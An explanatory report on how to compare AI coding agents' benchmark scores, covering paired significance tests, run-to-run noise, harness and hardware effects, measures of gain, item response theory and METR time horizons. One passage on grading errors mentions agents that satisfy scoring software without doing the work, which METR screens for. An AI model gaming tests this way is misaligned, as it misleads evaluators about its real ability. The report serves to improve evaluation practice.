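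Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the task-by-task results of the 134 entries they could analyse in July 2026. The top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks, and none of them solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 distinguished any of the ten. The two leaders each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other did not.

The leading agents mostly succeed on the same tasks. For a typical pair among the top 16 entries, the stronger agent solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If their successes were unrelated, the figure would be about 77%.

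Liu and colleagues tried dropping the tasks that everyone solves or fails, rescoring the top thirty entries on the 209 tasks that distinguish the top twenty. The spread between first and thirtieth place more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but they still couldn't separate any neighbouring entries. A company could make a gain look twice as large this way without any new evidence that its agent had improved.

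### Comparing two agents task by task

An evaluator who has only two agents' total scores has to treat them as independent samples. If each agent solves about 77% of 500 tasks, the gap must be at least about 5.2 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the agents attempted the same tasks and the results for each task are available, a paired test can detect smaller gaps.

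The standard test for comparing two agents on the same tasks is McNemar's test. It counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one. The test calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as lopsided as the actual one.

Neighbouring entries in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified typically differ on 61 tasks, which one agent solves and the other doesn't. If the two agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and the gap between their wins would stay within about 1.96 × √61, or 15.3, about 95% of the time. To have a significant lead at the 5% level, one agent would therefore need to win at least 39 of the tasks and lose 22. That lead of 17 tasks is 3.4 points on the 500-task benchmark. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance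 about 4% of the time, compared with about 7% for a split at least as uneven as 38 to 23.

The required gap depends on how many tasks the agents differ on:

| Tasks on which the agents differ | Smallest significant split | Gap on a 500-task benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 1.6 points |
| 36 | 25 to 11 | 2.8 points |
| 61 | 39 to 22 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 4.4 points |

Neighbouring entries in the top thirty are usually one task apart, far below the 17 needed for a significant difference, and none of the 29 pairs differed significantly. On the Test split, the full set of 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, the same significance test found differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. The larger number of tasks helped, but the entries were also much further apart, with scores from 0.2% to 52.6% and a typical gap of 42 tasks.

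Adding similar tasks to SWE-bench Verified would be a very slow way to separate its leading agents. If agents kept agreeing and disagreeing at the same rates, a typical pair ranked next to each other near the top would need about 26,000 tasks to show a statistically significant gap. It would be better to look for tasks that consistently favour one agent. If two agents got different results on 54 of every 500 tasks and one of them won 60% of those, about 900 tasks would be enough.

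In BOBA-Bench, pairing changed the result. On their first attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 187 of 280 chains and Claude Opus 5 completed 170, a gap of 6.1 points. An unpaired test gave a 16% probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good. But the models differed on only 59 chains, of which Opus 5.5 completed 38 and Opus 5 completed 21. The paired test, which uses only those chains, put the probability at 3.6%.

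Cuadron and Gupta tested 45 pairs of models. At the 5% level, about one comparison in 20 between equally good agents will look significant by chance. After a standard correction for the number of tests, the difference between the two Opus models was no longer significant. The correction matters even more on a long leaderboard. Among all 435 pairs in the SWE-bench Verified top thirty, Liu and colleagues found 194 significant differences before correction and 41 after.

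### No significant difference doesn't mean equal

Suppose two agents differ on 61 tasks and one wins 31 of them. That agent leads by 0.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9 points behind to 3.3 points ahead. The test has too little data to show whether the newer agent is about 3 points better or 3 points worse.

Groups of statistically tied agents need the same care. Agent A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A is clearly better than C. The number of groups also depends on the method. Liu and colleagues sorted the top thirty agents into three groups, but into two when they corrected for multiple tests. They warn that agents in the same group are not necessarily equally good.

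To show that two agents are nearly equal, an evaluator must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough results to rule out anything larger. Liu and Han used this approach to compare harnesses. Averaged over four models, the pass rate in Claude Code was 0.2 points higher than in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. The 90% interval ran from −0.9 to +1.2 points, which rules out an average difference of more than 2 points.

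Most intervals for individual models were too wide to rule out a 2-point difference, and some were too wide to rule out even 5 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, comparing one run of each harness would fail to detect a real 13-point difference about half the time, so a large improvement can look like no improvement on a small benchmark.

### Gaps smaller than the tests' errors

Errors in the tests add to the uncertainty. Dong and colleagues rechecked the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified using the results of SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests rejected 10.8% to 23.2% of each agent's passes. Neighbouring entries were usually only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

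Correcting these errors reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs in the ranking that had not been exactly tied. When Dong and colleagues instead deleted the same share of passes at random, about 8 pairs also reversed, usually between 4 and 11. The original order of neighbours was mostly noise, so almost any change of that size would have reshuffled it.

The stronger tests still narrowed down which agents might be the best, although they didn't statistically separate any two agents with adjacent ranks. Under the original tests, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader, compared with only five under the stronger tests.

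### Running the same agent twice

An agent's score can vary between runs even when the agent and the benchmark stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses, each at two randomness settings, and ran every combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. One agent averaged 31.4%, with individual runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%.

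Models normally choose their words partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which is meant to remove this randomness, didn't make the scores repeatable. Small rounding differences, which can depend on how a server groups its requests, may still change a word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and went on to try different solutions.

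In several of these experiments, scores had a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points from run to run. With this variation, two runs of the same agent could differ by 4 points. A developer who ran the agent ten times and published only the best result would raise the reported score by about 2.3 points on average.

Repeated runs reduce this noise, but detecting a small gain takes many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that an evaluator needs about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. The extra runs make the result more precise only for those 500 tasks, so the evaluator needs more tasks to find out whether the improvement extends to others.

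### Changing the harness

Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in nine harnesses. Liu and colleagues found that it solved between 168 and 317 tasks depending on the harness, a range of 29.8 percentage points. That is more than three times the spread of the top thirty entries. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

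These ranges may reflect more than differences between harnesses. Three leaderboard entries from the company EPAM list the same harness and the same Claude model, but solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. EPAM may have changed the harness between submissions or allowed more attempts. Scores can also depend on how a harness is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

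Liu and Han's own experiment was better controlled. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and reran many of the combinations unchanged. In a typical comparison on the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered 13% of the results, and so did rerunning the same agent. Changing the model altered 26%.

No harness was best for every model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the easier tasks. When the model's reply reached a length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt. This happened in 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks.

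*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) estimated how much the model and the harness each contribute to results across whole leaderboards. Most models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard appear in only one harness, which makes it impossible to separate the two effects reliably, so Bulut concentrated on models that appear in several harnesses and harnesses that run several models. The choice of model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14%, and the particular combination for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 91%, 5% and 4%.

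The SWE-bench estimates rest on only 35 entries, and the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%. The shares also describe leaderboards with both very weak and very strong models. Between two leading models of similar ability, the harness could still determine which one scores higher. To measure progress in models, evaluators should run both the old and new models in each harness, preferably using more than one harness, and rerun each combination.

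### Changing the computer

Even the memory available to the agent can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in the same harness, under six computing resource settings. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even for a moment, and the most generous had no limit.

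The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting, partly because fewer tasks crashed. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks at the strictest setting to 2.1% when the limit was three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% with no limit.

Fewer crashes explain only part of the improvement from more memory. Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but didn't significantly change the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost 4. The extra memory let the agent use methods that were impossible under the limit.

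One task, for example, involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models install a large set of data-science software, which can use up the memory before they have written any code. Others code the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. Both approaches work under a generous memory limit, but only the second works under a tight one, so changing the limit can change which agent looks better.

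The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Its engineers also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, perhaps because the service that runs the model was busier at some hours, but they didn't measure this. They recommend being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched the computing set-up.

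Technical problems can also change which tasks count. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when evaluating its o3 and o4-mini models. If an agent solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the missing 23. Comparing two agents only on the tasks both attempted removes this uncertainty, but it requires published results for every task.

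## Comparing percentage gains across benchmarks

A 6-point gain on one benchmark is hard to compare with a 57-point gain on another, because the tasks, tests and starting scores differ. Different ways of expressing the same gains can also lead to opposite conclusions.

### Four ways to state a gain

Suppose an agent's success rate rises from p to q. An evaluator can describe the change with any of these measures:

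- The gain in percentage points is q − p.
- The relative increase is (q − p)/p, the gain as a share of the old score.
- The share of failures removed is (q − p)/(1 − p), the gain as a share of what the old agent got wrong.
- The odds ratio is q/(1 − q) divided by p/(1 − p). Odds are the number of successes per failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

Here are all four for the gains that OpenAI reported on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro:

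| Measure | Verified, 74.9% → 80.9% | Pro, 23.3% → 80.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 6.0 | 57.0 |
| Relative increase | 8% | 245% |
| Failures removed | 24% | 74% |
| Odds ratio | 1.4 | 13 |

The gain on Pro is larger by every measure, about 3 times as large by share of failures removed and about 30 times as large by relative increase. The same rise in points gives a larger relative increase when the starting score is low, since going from 1% to 2% counts as 100%, whereas it removes a larger share of failures when the starting score is high, since going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. The odds ratio is symmetric between success and failure, and it is about 2 for both changes.

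The two gains also cover different periods. The Verified figure ends in February 2026. The Pro figure ends at 80.3%, which matches the score Anthropic reported in June for Claude Mythos 5 in its system card (the technical report published with a model). According to the same system card, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified. If the Verified period is extended to include that model, the gain rises from 6.0 points to 20.6, and the share of failures eliminated is 82%, slightly more than on Pro. Much of the contrast between "very slow" and "extremely fast" progress therefore comes from the choice of end date and measure.

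### One upgrade on three benchmarks

Comparing the same two models on each benchmark avoids the problem of dates. The system card also has scores for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. The Verified and Pro scores are averages of five runs. The FrontierCode scores are pass rates on Diamond, a difficult subset.

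| Measure | Verified, 88.6% → 95.0% | Pro, 69.2% → 80.0% | FrontierCode Diamond, 14.5% → 30.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 6.4 | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| Relative increase | 7% | 16% | 108% |
| Failures removed | 56% | 35% | 18% |
| Odds ratio | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The upgrade looks largest on FrontierCode and smallest on Verified when gains are measured in percentage points. The order reverses when they are measured by the share of failures removed. The odds ratio ranks FrontierCode first, Verified second and Pro third.

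The best measure depends on whether the reader wants to know how much work an upgrade saves in total or what share of the work it saves. Suppose a team gives an agent 1,000 issues and repairs its failures by hand. If the issues were like those in Verified, the upgrade would cut the number of repairs from 114 to 50. If they were like those in Pro, it would cut the number from 308 to 200, which would save more work in total but a smaller share of it.

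### Why small errors matter near 100%

On Verified, Opus 4.8 failed 57 of the 500 tasks on average and Fable 5 failed 25. The share of failures removed and the odds ratio both depend heavily on these small numbers, so a few wrong verdicts can change them a great deal. Here is the same gain under two hypothetical corrections:

| Case | Points | Failures removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as reported | 6.4 | 56% | 2.4 |
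| Drop 20 broken tasks that both models failed | 6.7 | 86% | 7.9 |
| Count 12 of Fable 5's passes as wrong | 4.0 | 35% | 1.6 |

Dropping the 20 tasks barely changes the gain in points but more than triples the odds ratio. Rejecting 12 of Fable 5's passes lowers the share of failures removed to 35%, the level on Pro. Rejecting 12 passes on Pro, where Fable 5 failed about 146 of 731 tasks, would lower the share only to 30%.

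Corrections of this size are quite possible, because OpenAI considered 82 of the tasks in Verified flawed. If both models solved all 418 of the others, Opus 4.8 passed 25 of the flawed tasks and Fable 5 passed 57, so the entire gain of 32 tasks would have come from flawed tasks.

When scores are this high, even a real difference of half a point has a noticeable effect on the odds ratio. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two products share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that pass some requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified, half a point more than Fable 5. Using Mythos 5's score instead of Fable 5's raises the odds ratio from 2.4 to 2.7.

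### Agents that attempted both benchmarks

No formula can make gains on different benchmarks equivalent, but agents that have attempted both provide a rough conversion. The system card includes five models with scores on both Verified and Pro:

| Model | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
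| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |

From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Fable 5, the Verified score rises by 14.4 points and the Pro score by 25.8. In this range, one point on Verified corresponds to about 1.8 points on Pro. The ratio could be quite different for weaker models. It also relies on scores that may come from different set-ups, because Anthropic took the Gemini scores from Google's reports or from leaderboards.

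The same approach works with shared tasks. If two benchmarks have 50 tasks in common, an evaluator can use those 50 to check whether the agents tested on one are stronger than the agents tested on the other. Exam boards do this when they repeat some questions from one year to the next.

A conversion still doesn't show how much better an agent has become. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares this problem with measuring temperature. One degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature, but nobody knows whether one benchmark point always represents the same increase in ability. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but researchers need a scale with equal steps to say how much better it is or whether progress is speeding up.

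### Item response theory

Test designers face a similar problem when students take different versions of an exam. Their main tool is item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

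An agent has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7, on every task. To estimate the values, a researcher:

1. records which agents passed which tasks;
2. starts with a guess for each ability and difficulty, and calculates how likely the recorded results would be;
3. adjusts the guesses until the recorded results are as likely as possible;
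4. chooses a zero point and a unit, since only the differences between values affect the results.

The agents can attempt different tasks, but those tasks must overlap enough to link the agents. If one group of agents took only benchmark X and another took only benchmark Y, the method couldn't determine whether the first group was stronger or had easier tasks.

The formula also shows why percentage points are a poor guide to ability. Suppose a new agent has an ability of 2 and the old one has an ability of 1:

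| Difficulty of every task | Old agent | New agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 15 points |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 23 points |
| 6 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1 point |

The improvement in ability is identical in every row, and so is the odds ratio. However, equal improvements produce equal odds ratios in total scores only when the tasks are equally hard. Suppose an upgrade triples an agent's odds of success on every task. If the agent had a 50% chance on each task, its score rises from 50% to 75%. If it had a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, its score rises from 50% to only 61%. The odds ratio for the whole benchmark is then 1.5 instead of 3. Item response theory avoids this problem by modeling the chance of success on each task instead of the total score.

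The simple formula assumes that one ability determines success on all tasks, and that every task separates strong agents from weak ones equally sharply. Researchers can relax the second assumption by giving each task its own slope. The first assumption is harder to relax, and it fails if one agent is better at databases and another at websites.

Tests that reject every solution make a task look extremely hard but barely affect comparisons between agents. Occasional false rejections distort comparisons more because, under the formula, a strong agent should pass easy tasks almost every time. Suppose two agents truly succeed on 50% and 99.5% of equally hard tasks, a difference of 5.3 units of ability. If the verifier rejects 5% of correct work at random, their scores become 47.5% and 94.5%, and the estimated difference shrinks to 2.9 units.

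A researcher can allow for such errors by adding a floor and a ceiling to the curve, provided the errors affect all agents equally. If one agent has memorised solutions or makes mistakes that the tests miss, the method will overestimate its ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same idea to combine many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates one overall ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark instead of a difficulty for each task. A model's percentage score on a benchmark replaces its chance of success on a task. Harder benchmarks separate the newest models, and benchmarks on which those models already score near the maximum can still help to place older ones.

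Epoch set the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported that by November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating the previous high of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

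A 5-point gain on the index can be compared with the past rate of progress, although it doesn't correspond to a fixed gain on any one benchmark. Epoch found in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 5 points represent about four months of progress, and the 13-point rise from June to November represents about eleven months. These estimates can shift as Epoch adds results.

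This comparison assumes that the benchmarks all measure roughly the same general ability and that the curve has the right shape. If broken tests keep every model below 85% on one benchmark, fitting a curve that rises to 100% will attribute the missing 15 points to a lack of ability or produce too shallow a slope. Combining benchmarks dilutes an error that affects only one of them but does not remove a fault that many share, such as tasks whose solutions are in the training data.

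The choice of benchmarks also limits how far a gain can be generalized. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check.

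### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses ability in a unit from outside the benchmark: the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled contractors attempt each task while METR times them, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person. An agent then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

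odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the agent has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is 30 minutes.

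With β equal to 1, doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success on every task. A time horizon is therefore closely related to the odds ratio, but it is measured in human working time, not the agent's, which is usually much shorter. A horizon also does not mean that the agent has an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

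#### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

METR plots time horizons so that each doubling takes up the same space, which suggests that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve.

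Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. An early model whose horizon rose from 4 to 15 minutes may have improved very little. On held-out data, a curve with this bend predicted success better than a straight line.

Human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared such estimates with measured times, and the results suggested that 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set, but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly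 available tasks. Most of that difference came from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well.

#### How grading errors change a horizon

A false reject on a long task usually shortens the estimated horizon, but one on a very short task can lengthen it. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently, which can raise the estimate for long tasks.

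METR demonstrated this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The original failures may have been the model's own mistakes, but grading errors on those tasks would distort the curve in the same way.

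False accepts can lengthen a horizon, particularly if agents satisfy the scoring software without doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding whether to change the score. The horizon also depends on the criterion for success. In METR's maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about six times as long under test grading as under human review.

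The rate of progress is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. If an error multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, the horizons' doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

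Time horizons from different benchmarks are also not necessarily comparable, because they are based on how long different groups of people take to do the tasks. METR timed experienced contractors, some of whom could use AI tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model's estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would take without AI.

Productivity at work is another possible outside unit, but it has similar problems. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, review field experiments in which developers using AI completed 26% more tasks a week, and trials that found a 19% slowdown. They argue that these results are consistent when you account for their method, scope and period of measurement.

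### Why the newest models are harder to measure

METR's older set of tasks had become too easy for the best models by early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated their lengths instead of timing people on them. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

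METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and warns that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Long tasks are expensive to build and time, since each human attempt takes days of skilled work. People are also becoming a less useful benchmark. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Much of the remaining difference between models and people is in work that software can't easily score.

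*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update includes some work of this kind. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't show that models can do research work that takes a person 27 hours.

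### What a report of a gain should state

Because no single number can carry all this information, a report should give readers enough detail to calculate other measures and judge the errors. The following example shows the minimum, using invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Both scores | 70.0% for the older agent, 76.0% for the newer one |
| Task count | The same 500 tasks for both agents |
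| Criterion | Every required test must pass, and a refusal counts as a failure |
| Verifier version and error rates | Version 2.1. It passed 12% of the older agent's wrong work and 15% of the newer agent's, and rejected 6% and 5% of their correct work |
| Harness | The same version, effort setting, time limit and memory for both agents |
| Attempts | One per task, with no retries or selection |
| Paired uncertainty | The newer agent alone solved 60 tasks and the older one alone solved 30, so the 95% interval for the gain is 2.3 to 9.7 points |

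From these entries, a reader can calculate that the upgrade reduced failures by 20% and had an odds ratio of 1.4. Correcting each score for the verifier's errors gives a gain of about 5.5 points. The report would also need to include the number of labels used to estimate each error rate to show how uncertain that gain is.

Leaving even one scoring rule out of a report can hide the fact that a different rule would reverse the result. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. But Fable 5's safeguards stopped it in 20.9% of the attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that outside evaluators could either allow this substitution or count the refusal as a failure. If they counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, which is at least 3.6 points below Opus 4.8 instead of 1.6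 points above it.

Scores can also differ when the harness is the same. Anthropic ran GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark in mini-SWE-agent and got 83%, while the leaderboard's maintainers got 81% with the same harness and effort setting. So a report should also say who ran each agent and on what equipment.

Ganhotra would go further and require an audit trail for every leaderboard, listing the hidden requirements in the tests, describing the checks for leaked solutions, and giving a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. He wants companies to apply the same standard to their private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe the benchmark's composition. The gain would be about 5 tasks if the benchmark had 100, which could easily be chance, but 92 tasks if it had 2,000,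 which would be much harder to explain by chance.
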